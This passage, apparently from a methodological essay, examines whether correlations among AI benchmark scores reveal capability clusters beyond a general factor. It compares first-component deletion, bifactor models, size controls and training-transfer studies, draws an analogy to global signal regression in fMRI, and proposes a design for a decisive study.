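| Full leaderboard | About 0.5 | 0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |

Controlling for size closes only about a sixth of the gap between the two correlations, which suggests that size is not the main cause. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that the selection of models or differences in training may also matter.

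The subset consists of the models with public scores for every subtask, and well-known models are overrepresented in it. If these models became well known because of high overall scores, this selection would lower the correlation. However, keeping only the half of models with the highest combined scores on the two tests would lower a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.04. Lowering it to −0.64 would require much stricter selection or a real trade-off.

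Training methods could produce such a trade-off. Hardy and colleagues estimated how different types of model perform on each benchmark after accounting for general ability. Models with a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, did better on MATH (+0.29 in the units of their statistical model) and worse on MuSR (−1.03). For six of the seven types, the two estimates had opposite signs. However, all seven types share a baseline and most of the MuSR estimates were not very reliable, which weakens this evidence.

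A proponent of capability clusters can accept all these findings and reply that specialised models do differ in their capabilities. If one ability determined every score, no choice of training data could produce a model that leads others in programming but trails them in mathematics. In Sha and Zhao's analysis of BigCodeBench, the second component separated models built for programming from general-purpose ones. That component reflects the developers' intentions, but it may also reflect an ability they succeeded in training.

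This reply shows that abilities can differ, but not that the benchmarks in a group depend on the same ability. A company that sells a programming assistant has reasons to train its models to fix bugs, operate a computer and complete long tasks. Its models will do well on all three even if each skill requires separate training. Training a model on only one of the skills would help decide between the explanations. Scores on the other two should rise by more than the model's general improvement implies if the three share an ability, but not if only the company's priorities connect them.

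## Does deleting the first component remove only the general factor?

Deleting the first component always removes more than the general factor, so the correlations left after filtering are not easy to interpret. An example with a known structure shows how much extra is removed, and when that is enough to hide a cluster.

### What the first component contains

The earlier example had 12 benchmarks in three groups of four, with correlations of 0.7 within groups and 0.5 between them. Suppose general ability accounts for 0.5 of each benchmark's variance, a group ability (mathematics, coding or images) for 0.2, and factors specific to that benchmark for the remaining 0.3. General ability then contributes 0.5 to the correlation between any two benchmarks, and the group ability adds 0.2 if both are in the same group.

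The first component gives all 12 benchmarks equal weight. General ability supplies 85% of its variance, the three group abilities supply 11%, and the remainders supply 4%. Deleting it therefore also deletes part of what the analyst is looking for. It takes 0.59 from every correlation, although general ability contributed only 0.50. After standardising what is left, the correlations are:

| | Same group | Different groups |
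|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| True general factor removed | 0.40 | 0 |
| First component deleted | 0.27 | −0.22 |

This example has no trade-off between mathematics and coding, although the last row suggests that models good at mathematics tend to be bad at coding for their general level.

The negative correlations follow from arithmetic. The deleted component was the sum of the 12 scores, so what remains of the 12 scores adds up to zero for every model. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others, so each benchmark's correlations with the other 11 add up to −1, and their average is −1/11, or −0.09.

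The same average would appear if the scores contained one general factor and no groups. A residual correlation should therefore be compared with a baseline of about −1/(N − 1), not 0. For 12 benchmarks, this baseline is close to 0. For the five benchmarks from which Krakauer removed the first component, it is −0.25, so a moderately negative correlation there is not evidence of a division between abilities.

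With equal groups, the excess that deletion takes from each correlation is

group share / number of groups + remainder share / number of benchmarks,

which is 0.2/3 + 0.3/12 = 0.09 in the example. With more groups, the group abilities cancel out better in the sum, and the first component comes closer to pure general ability:

| Groups of four benchmarks | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
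| 2 | 0.17 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 0.38 | −0.03 |

Adding benchmarks to the same three groups helps much less than adding new groups. Even with 40 benchmarks in each group, the residual correlations are 0.30 and −0.16.

When the groups are equal, the procedure finds them despite the distortion, because pairs from the same group still have the highest correlations. The distortion only makes the groups look anti-correlated with each other, like the stock groups that MacMahon and Garlaschelli found.

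### When one group has most of the benchmarks

The problem is worse when the groups differ in size. If eight of the 12 benchmarks test mathematics, two test coding and two test images, with the same correlations of 0.7 and 0.5, the first component gives more weight to mathematics. Ability specific to mathematics supplies 16% of the component's variance, compared with less than 1% each for coding and images.

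| Pair | True general factor removed | First component deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Two coding or two image benchmarks | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics and another subject | 0 | −0.21 |
| Coding and images | 0 | 0.04 |

Mathematics, the ability covered by the most benchmarks, no longer shows up in the residual correlations, as happened to the banks in the market of 80 banks and 20 oil companies. An analyst relying on these correlations would conclude that mathematics is nothing more than general ability.

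The grouping step makes a different mistake by merging coding with images. Once the noise is filtered out too, the mathematics benchmarks have slightly positive entries with one another, so they stay together. But the entry between coding and images is also positive, at 0.02, so merging them raises the total within groups. The procedure would therefore report two clusters, mathematics and everything else, even with unlimited data.

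Real tables can be just as lopsided. Ilić and Gignac's table drew mostly on MMLU, so its first component probably includes some of what the MMLU tests share only with each other.

One remedy is to use equal numbers of benchmarks from each subject. With two from each, the residual correlations are 0.22 within groups and −0.30 between them, and all three groups are visible again. This requires sorting the benchmarks by subject beforehand, which is partly what the analysis was supposed to do.

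### The same dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem since 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In people at rest, the signals from most voxels are positively correlated. Part of this correlation comes from breathing, heartbeat and head motion, so many researchers average the signal over the whole brain and subtract from each voxel's signal the part that this average predicts. This step, called global signal regression, is close to deleting the first component.

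An influential 2005 study used it and reported that the resting brain contains two networks whose activity moves in opposite directions. One is active during daydreaming and the other during demanding tasks.

Murphy, Birn and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, showed that the regression would produce negative correlations in any case. After the regression, the voxels' signals add up to zero at every moment. Each voxel's signal is then the opposite of the sum of all the others, so its covariances with them must add up to a negative number. Murphy and colleagues stated this for correlations, but there it is only approximately true because some voxels vary more than others. They concluded that the regression was the most likely cause of the opposed networks.

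Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012), in *Trouble at Rest*, simulated a brain much like the 12-benchmark example, with three unrelated regions and a shared background signal. Removing the true background left the regions uncorrelated, as it should, but removing the global average made them negatively correlated. With M unrelated regions of equal size and no other noise, that correlation would be −1/(M − 1), or −0.5 for three regions.

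They considered negative correlations a lesser problem than distorted comparisons between groups of people. The regression can distort these comparisons because the size of the bias depends on all the true correlations and on the sizes of the regions. Suppose all three regions are unrelated in one group, while in another group the first two have a correlation of 0.5. After the regression, all three correlations are −0.5 in the first group. In the second group, the first two regions have a correlation of −0.14, and each has a correlation of −0.65 with the third. All three correlations now differ between the groups, although only one did before. Comparing benchmark clusters between older and newer models would run the same risk.

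The concern also applies to real data. *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) compared people with autism and matched controls. Global signal regression changed which pairs of brain regions had the highest correlations, and it reversed the direction of differences between the two groups. Changes in rank order matter for clustering. In the lopsided benchmark example, deleting the first component ranks the correlation between coding and images above the correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, although only the mathematics pair shares a group ability.

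However, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Anticorrelations in resting state networks without global signal regression*, reported negative correlations without using the disputed regression. Michael Fox, who led the 2005 study, confirmed the mathematical result in 2009 but argued that the regression was still useful, partly because it made the correlations match the brain's anatomy better.

Fox and Kevin Murphy later reviewed the evidence together in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (Murphy and Fox, 2017). They agree that the regression forces each person's values to average zero, and that it can create negative correlations where none existed. They also agree that the mathematics doesn't determine which regions become negatively correlated, or whether the same regions do so across people. So even though the existence of negative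 correlations isn't informative, their location and consistency can be.

Without an independent measurement, it is hard to test whether a particular negative correlation is real. Murphy and Fox cite electrical recordings from the surface of the brain that confirmed some of the negative correlations but not others. One such correlation appeared in awake rats with and without the regression, but was absent in anaesthetised rats even with the regression.

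They conclude that no single way of processing the data is right, because whether to keep or remove the shared signal depends on what the researcher wants to find. Saad and colleagues had earlier advised against the regression altogether. Researchers still use it. For example, the mouse study *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* uses it and tries to explain the negative correlations that appear after it.

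### Estimating the general factor with a bifactor model

The bifactor model, which Ilić and Gignac also used, separates general ability from group abilities by using pairs of benchmarks that share only general ability. It assumes that the general factor, the group factors and each benchmark's remainder are uncorrelated with one another. In the 12-benchmark example, benchmarks from different groups correlate at 0.5, so general ability must account for 0.5 of the variance. Benchmarks from the same group correlate at 0.7, so their group ability accounts for the additional 0.2.

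If benchmarks depend on general ability to different degrees, three of them from three different groups are enough to find each one's share. For the first, it is

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

This formula doesn't include the number of benchmarks in each group, so it gives the same result for the table with eight mathematics benchmarks as for the balanced one.

The analyst has to specify the groups in advance, and there should be at least three. With two groups, a correlation of 0.5 between them could mean that general ability accounts for half the variance in both, or for 62.5% in one and 40% in the other. The finance procedure can suggest the groups, but in the lopsided example it would suggest only two.

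Hardy and colleagues compared the bifactor model with five alternatives, using answers to individual questions from the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In each of 400 rounds, they drew a small random set of questions from every benchmark, fitted all six models and tested how well each predicted answers it wasn't fitted to. They also refitted the models after randomly reassigning the questions to benchmarks, which shows how much of a model's fit comes from its flexibility alone.

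The fit index in the table below is 0 for a model that assumes no correlations. A value of 0.95 or more is a good fit, as with the Tucker-Lewis index. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Structure | Fit | Fit with questions reassigned | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
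| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities, no general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it fits well and predicts accurately. But a model with six unrelated abilities predicts held-out answers just as well, even though it wrongly implies that the benchmarks don't correlate at all. Predicting whether an AI model will solve a mathematics question mostly requires knowing how it did on other mathematics questions. This kind of held-out accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how benchmarks relate to one another, so the case for a general factor rests on how well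 the bifactor model fits.

The bifactor model fits better than a single general factor by 0.08. When the groups are assigned at random, it still fits better by about 0.04, so nearly half of the improvement comes from the model's flexibility. The rest is evidence that questions from the same benchmark share something besides general ability, though that could be an answer format as easily as a skill. Since each of the six group factors belongs to a single benchmark, this comparison can't show that any ability spans several benchmarks.

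The very low accuracy of the two models with correlated abilities seems more likely to come from a fault in how the software calculated the ability scores than from overfitting. Hardy and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, but the model with six correlated abilities has only nine more parameters than the one in which a general factor acts through those abilities, and the two fit equally well. With thousands of language models in the data, nine extra parameters shouldn't cut the AUC from 0.94 to 0.73.

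The bifactor results also indicate which benchmarks measure something besides the general factor. Reliability, which is 1 for a measurement without error, was 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval (instruction following) and 0.62 for the factor specific to MATH. It was between 0.25 and 0.29 for MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. Small samples of questions lower all these values, but instruction following and mathematics are the best candidates for abilities that remain after removing the general factor.

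All the statistical models overestimated the correlation between MuSR and IFEval questions. A bifactor model doesn't force residual correlations to be negative, so this overestimate is better evidence of a trade-off than a negative correlation left by deleting the first component. Language models that use a chat template do worse on MuSR but better on the IFEval factor (+1.82), which also suggests a trade-off.

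### Removing model size instead

Saad and colleagues recommend removing influences that researchers have measured separately, such as heartbeat and breathing, instead of removing an average of the signals under study. For benchmarks, the obvious candidates are a model's size and the computing power used to train it. The analyst fits each benchmark's scores to model size and correlates the residuals. Since size isn't calculated from the scores, this doesn't force any correlations to be negative.

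Kearns removed the effect of model size in data from 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BBH, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, which is still about half of the total variance.

Size therefore explains only part of what the subtasks have in common. If size accounts for half of the variance in general ability in the 12-benchmark example, removing size leaves correlations of 0.60 within groups and 0.33 between them, compared with 0.40 and 0 after removing all of general ability. Removing size thus leaves some of general ability in the correlations, while deleting the first component removes more than general ability.

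Controlling for model size can also remove part of a narrower ability. In Hardy and colleagues' estimates, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 1.05 units higher on the general factor and 0.52 units higher on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro. The factors specific to the other five benchmarks hardly changed with size. Larger models apparently know more than their general ability implies, so controlling for size would weaken a knowledge cluster while leaving an instruction-following cluster intact. The method also can't be used on most proprietary models, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

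Kearns goes further and builds size into a factor model, the "structured capabilities model", in which each ability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns first converts the scores to logits, with a correction for guessing. In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the subtasks. In the new model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size and that the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac is best explained the same way.

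The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a model that used logits but left out size, and its two largest factors had 41% and 37%. The conversion to logits broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The factors in these models can also correlate, so a general factor could persist in their correlations, as it did in the study by Burnell and colleagues.

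Adding size improved the Akaike criterion by about 3,300 points for the logit data. This is expected if size helps predict scores, which it would do whether or not a general ability exists.

The out-of-sample test measured how well abilities estimated from 18 subtasks could predict scores on the nineteenth. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to learn how those scores depend on the abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error over all 19 subtasks, and again without "temporal sequences", the hardest subtask to predict.

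| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| First five principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The new model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of its average advantage came from one subtask, temporal sequences. The comparison also changed several things at once, including the input data, since the principal components came from raw scores and the factors from logits.

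The last row is more informative because it shows that size alone predicted far worse than either set of abilities. If the dominant factor were only a stand-in for size, a model's scores on 18 other subtasks should have added little to knowing its size.

The three main factors in the new model may partly reflect how difficult the tests are, since difficulty can split tests of a single ability into groups. Kearns reports that the first factor rises in fairly small models and covers tasks such as counting objects. The second appears in larger models and covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers multi-step tracking.

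### Why a good fit doesn't establish a single ability

Even a perfect fit would not establish what the general factor is. The correlations in the 12-benchmark example could come from one general ability and three unrelated group abilities or, with no general ability, from three abilities that correlate at 0.71 (0.5/0.7) with one another. Both explanations give exactly the same correlation matrix. Hardy and colleagues' real data are nearly as ambiguous because six correlated abilities and a general factor acting through six abilities both fit at 0.80.

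The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the 1916 argument about overlapping small abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws equally on 500 of them. Two benchmarks whose skills are chosen independently will share about 250, so their correlation is about 250/500, or 0.5. If two mathematics benchmarks share 350, their correlation is 0.7. This reproduces the whole example, even though no skill affects every benchmark.

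Thomson's model passes the usual test for a single factor. If each benchmark uses a random selection of skills, and one uses a fraction p₁ of them and another a fraction p₂, their expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂. This is a product of two loadings, as in the one-factor model, so the rule for four benchmarks also holds. The general factor then measures how many of the small skills an AI model has.

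In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. In a simple version, ability i ends up at the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (the sum of all the other abilities),

where Kᵢ is the level it would have reached alone and m is the strength of the help. With 12 abilities whose K values are unrelated, an m of only 0.064 is enough to give every pair a correlation of 0.5. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although the model contains only many small effects of one ability on another. For language models, this could mean that learning to program makes it easier to learn mathematics, and the reverse.

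Whichever explanation is correct, a bifactor model of the example leaves 0.40 within groups and 0 between them. But the explanations imply different effects of training. If a general ability and separate group abilities produce the scores, practice that improves only the mathematics ability should leave coding unchanged. In Thomson's model, coding should improve to the extent that it uses the skills practised. Under mutualism, it should improve because mathematics helps it grow.

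## Do the clusters reappear in new data and predict anything?

A cluster of benchmarks can remain after all the filtering and still be a coincidence of which models were tested. If the cluster reflects an ability, it should reappear among other models, agree with evidence other than the scores, and help predict how models answer new questions. In the hardest test, training models on one benchmark in the cluster should raise their scores on the others more than on benchmarks outside it.

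### Repetition in other models

BigCodeBench, the set of 1,140 programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models. Apart from other versions of BigCodeBench, the highest value Sha and Zhao found among 22 benchmarks was 7.9. But pass-or-fail scores inflate this measure, and correcting for this lowers the 29 to about 16. Eight components were larger than those from shuffled data, but only one or two reappeared in random halves of the models.

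Halving the number of models also makes real components harder to find. The last column below estimates how well real components of these sizes would agree between two halves of about 76 independent models each, using the earlier formula for squared overlap.

| Component | Share of variance | Observed correlation between halves | Expected correlation if real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.5% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
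| Second | 3.8% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Third | 2.2% | Below 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 1.5% | Below 0.5 | 0.43 |

The second component, which separates models built for programming from general-purpose ones, is nearly as stable as a real component should be, but the third falls short. From the fourth onwards, a correlation below 0.5 is only weak evidence that a component isn't real, because even a real one would be this unstable with so few models.

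A component can be easy to interpret without being reliable. BigCodeBench's ninth component is not among the eight that exceeded the level found in shuffled data, even though it seems to separate two distinct skills. The tasks at one end involve web scraping, those at the other involve data analysis, and the two groups have no software libraries in common.

In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues studied a wider range of tests, using the scores of 157 AI models on 86 tasks from six test suites. They found that the scores had an effective rank of 8. In their statistical model, each score depends on a few underlying dimensions plus noise. They used an AI model's results on some tasks to calculate ranges for its scores on others. Ranges meant to contain the actual score 95% of the time came within 0.8 percentage points of that target.

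This shows that a few dimensions can describe many tasks, but not that the dimensions are separate abilities. If two of them were mathematics and coding, replacing them with their sum and difference would give exactly the same predictions.

Maimon and colleagues also kept eight factors, but the matching number means little. The three studies used different rules to count dimensions, and BigCodeBench's eight components all come from programming tasks, while Maimon and colleagues' factors cover subjects such as medicine and ethics.

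Models can rank differently even on two editions of the same exam. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated models' abilities separately from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of estimates. This is about the same as the median correlation of 0.79 that Epoch AI found between different benchmarks in the same category. The AIME comparison was small, but it suggests that a new mathematics benchmark could belong to a mathematics cluster without correlating very highly with the other benchmarks in it.

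### Agreement with evidence from ordinary text

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared benchmarks using models' perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. They measured the perplexity of 32 models on billions of tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. For each of 89 benchmarks, they looked for a small set of tokens, called the benchmark's "signature", whose perplexity predicted the models' scores. Two benchmarks overlap if the same models have unusually high perplexity on both signatures.

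The average signature overlap was 0.285 between benchmarks with the same function, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.105 between benchmarks with different functions. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, while coding was the most isolated function. Score correlations separated the functions much less clearly. They were high almost everywhere and highest among benchmarks from the same test suite or with the same question format. For example, scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. Suite and format had no significant effect on signature overlap.

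Wu and colleagues conclude that signatures show the relations between abilities better than scores do. However, their method standardises perplexity within each model, which removes much of the advantage that strong models have on all text, while the score correlations still include general ability. A fairer comparison would first remove the general factor from the score correlations.

The signatures also depend partly on the scores, because the method selects tokens that predict the scores of the same 32 models. With so many candidates, some will predict the scores by chance. Among a billion unrelated tokens, the best would correlate at about 0.8 with any list of 32 scores. Wu and colleagues report that their results hold up in robustness checks, including one on models left out of the token selection.

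The signatures support some subject groups but not all. Benchmarks about the humanities and culture overlapped less with one another than benchmarks from different categories typically did. Logic benchmarks overlapped more with instruction-following benchmarks than benchmarks within a single function did with one another, perhaps because logic tests also require a model to follow detailed instructions.

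### Predicting answers from skills

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) formed groups from the content of the questions instead of the correlations between scores. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, and a clustering algorithm combined the labels into 100 skills. Human annotators checked a sample of 780 pairs of skills and questions, and in 84% of the pairs a majority agreed that the question needed the skill. A neural network then estimated how well each of 3,811 models had mastered each skill.

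One held-out question from BBH, about people trading books, required models to follow a sequence of events and keep track of who held which object. Models that had mastered both skills did much better than those that had mastered only one. But a single general ability could produce nearly the same pattern. The last column shows the pattern expected if general ability were the only thing connecting the two skill estimates and success on the question, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two of them. In this calculation, half the models count as having mastered each skill and 38% answer correctly.

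| Skills mastered | Models answering correctly | Expected with only a general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 75% |
| One | 22% or 33%, depending on the skill | 30% |
| Neither | 10% | 5% |

Models with both skills tend to be better models overall, so this question can't separate the skills from general ability. Arda and colleagues ran a better test on 41 skills. They correlated models' estimated mastery of each skill with their accuracy on new questions requiring it, after removing the effect of their accuracy on the training questions. For comparison, they repeated both calculations after randomly reassigning the new questions to skills within each benchmark.

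| Accuracy removed | Remaining correlation | With random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not calculated |

The skills therefore contain a little information beyond general ability and the benchmark a question comes from. A correlation of 0.135 corresponds to less than 2% of the remaining variance. Almost none of that information is left once the subtasks are known, so the estimated skills mostly reproduce divisions that the benchmarks' designers had already made.

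A capability cluster should also help predict scores on a benchmark it has never been fitted to. Arda and colleagues tested this by training the network without MuSR and IFEval, then using the skill estimates to choose a model for each question in these benchmarks:

| Method of choosing a model | Accuracy on MuSR | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Always the strongest model on the training questions | 46.7% | 73.1% |
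| By estimated skills | 47.0% | 41.0% |

General ability carried over to both benchmarks, but the skill estimates added almost nothing on MuSR and failed on IFEval. Some instruction-following skills had no training questions, although these skills affected only 23% of IFEval's questions. The network also estimates the difficulty of new questions from their text, and errors in those estimates could contribute to the failure.

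Choosing a model by skill did work better when the network trained on questions from all five benchmarks. It gave 65.7% correct answers on held-out questions, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. More than half of the gain came from MATH, where the strongest model overall did poorly. Using a model with high MATH scores for those questions might have produced much of the same gain.

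Arda and colleagues also point out that, on 38% of the held-out questions, at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters was right and the strongest model was wrong. This is weak evidence of specialised skills. These are 723 of the roughly 732 questions that the strongest model got wrong, and with so many smaller models, some will guess correctly.

The relations between skills differed between model families. Arda and colleagues linked two skills if models with the rarer one nearly always had the more common one too, but not the reverse. They compared the links found separately in five families, including Llama and Qwen. Any two families shared only 9% to 31% of the links found in either. The links depend on where the researchers set the threshold for mastery, so some of this disagreement is probably noise.

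### Training on part of a cluster

In the equation with general ability g and a narrower ability s, the gain from training is

gain = a × (change in g) + b × (change in s),

plus any change specific to the benchmark. Training can raise general ability as well, so a gain on a related benchmark isn't enough to show that a cluster exists.

As a rough test, Arda and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of models in 81 pairs. The tuned versions had higher estimated mastery of instruction-following skills, but their estimated mastery of skills associated with MuSR was lower on average in every family. This fits the trade-off that Hardy and colleagues found on the same leaderboard. But the instruction-following skills came mainly from a single benchmark, IFEval, so the result doesn't show that scores on other instruction-following tests would improve.

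In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then tested them on 20 benchmarks in four categories. Models of the same size differed only in their training data, so differences in developer, release date or number of parameters couldn't explain the correlations among their scores. In models with 240 million parameters, mixtures that raised scores on one benchmark often lowered scores on others in the same category, whereas in models with 1 billion parameters, benchmark scores tended to rise together.

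Perhaps tests in a category draw on a shared ability only when a model is large enough, but nine mixtures are too few to be sure, because a correlation based on nine observations has a standard error of about 0.35. Fan and colleagues also compared accuracy on different benchmarks only within categories, so the improvement at 1 billion parameters could reflect general ability.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, come closer to the required comparison. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using either a mixture of difficulties or mainly harder problems:

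| Test | Subject | After mixed problems | After harder problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC | Mathematics | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab | Questions about tables | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt | Questions about tables | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

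Scores rose on all three mathematics tests and fell by an average of 2.3 points on the other four. A change in general ability alone can't explain this split. Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to difficulty, since scores outside mathematics fell most on the two easier tests. MATH500 is also easy for this model, but its score rose, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The comparison covers only one model, and the drop on HumanEval is about 15 problems.

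In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained models on one of six subjects at a time. Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved after training on almost any subject. Scores in logic, program simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same subject. They suggest that the base models already had much of the knowledge needed for the first three subjects, and that training on other subjects helped the models use it.

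*When Domains Interact* (2026) found similar limits to transfer. Training on logic raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on other subjects mostly left it near 30%. Accuracy on a puzzle test reached about 30% after puzzle training, but barely improved after training on anything else, including logic. Puzzle training raised logic accuracy more than mathematics or science training did. Transfer can therefore be stronger in one direction than the other, which a correlation matrix can't show because correlations are symmetric.

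The clearest evidence for a cluster comes from price negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained copies of a small model in six social environments and tested each copy in all six. Two of the environments, Craigslist and Marketplace, involve bargaining over prices. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the two largest gains in environments that a copy had not trained in.

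Marketplace training had almost no average effect on the other five environments. Craigslist, one of the five, gained 0.184, so the remaining four must have lost about 0.05 each on average. The two bargaining tasks thus share something that the others don't, though it may be only a procedure for making offers. A cluster of two tasks is also weak evidence about broad abilities such as mathematics.

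Other training gains carry over from one subject to another. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games did poorly at the games but improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a category called cognition. The paper suggests that the models learned from the games to satisfy several constraints at once. Some of the gain could come from learning to format answers correctly, which the training also rewarded.

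In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code model on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. Its scores rose on all six external coding benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. It also improved when working through software tools it hadn't used in training. These results show transfer within coding, but the study included no benchmarks outside coding for comparison.

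Earlier work by the same group provides part of the missing comparison. Training that used long office tasks and included no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro (repairing and extending software) from 20.5% to 26.3%. This 5.8-point gain is slightly larger than Kimi's 4.7-point gain on the same benchmark from coding practice, but the gains aren't directly comparable because the starting scores were very different.

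Mehta and colleagues conclude that their coding tasks taught Kimi to meet every requirement and check its own results more than they taught it new technical knowledge. If office and coding tasks both depend on these skills, the benchmarks in Epoch AI's second component may group together because of the shared skills, not just because of Anthropic's priorities. The evidence would be stronger if the same training raised scores on long tasks more than on short science or mathematics questions.

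### Design of a decisive study

No single one of these studies can decide among the three views. A decisive study would look for groups in one set of models, fix them in advance, and test them on new models, new benchmarks and training:

1. Choose at least 12 benchmarks from three or more subjects, with equal numbers from each. Every subject should include easy and difficult tests, older and newer ones, and both multiple-choice and written answers. Each benchmark should have about 1,000 questions.
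2. Use one entry per independent model, and reserve all models from some developers for later.
3. Analyse both scores and gains between successive models from the same developer. Set the corrected noise edge by simulating tables with one general factor.
4. Remove the general factor in two ways, by deleting the first component and by fitting a bifactor model. Keep only groups that appear with both methods.
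5. Publish the groups, then score the reserved models on the original benchmarks and on new ones.
6. Train copies of several open models on one benchmark from each group. Train control copies for the same length of time on unrelated tasks with the same answer formats.

Fixing the groups in advance greatly reduces the number of models needed to test them. Twelve benchmarks in three equal groups form 18 pairs within groups and 48 between them. If the benchmarks are unrelated once the general factor is removed, the difference between the average within-group and between-group correlations has a standard error of about 0.06 with 20 independent models. Epoch AI's medians implied a correlation of about 0.34 within categories, and a cluster that strong would be easy to confirm.

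*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares each trained model with its own base model. It combines the results within each subject using odds ratios, which make gains from different starting scores comparable. The odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so a rise from 10% to 18% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds.

The three views predict different results:

| Test | One general factor plus noise | Capability clusters | Developers, dates and difficulty |
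|---|---|---|---|
| Models from reserved developers | No groups remain | The same groups reappear | The groups weaken or change |
| New benchmarks | They fit no group consistently | They join the group for their subject | They join benchmarks of similar age, difficulty or format |
| Gains between successive models | Benchmarks rise according to their dependence on general ability | Benchmarks in the same group rise together, whoever built the model | Which benchmarks rise together depends on the developer |
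| Training on one benchmark | Others rise only as far as general ability does | Others in its group rise more than those outside | Others in its group gain no more than similar benchmarks outside it |

The training test matters most because the other tests can't rule out that the clusters come from priorities all developers share. If every company works on coding, computer use and office work, scores on these tasks could cluster in every set of models even if the tasks don't depend on a common ability.
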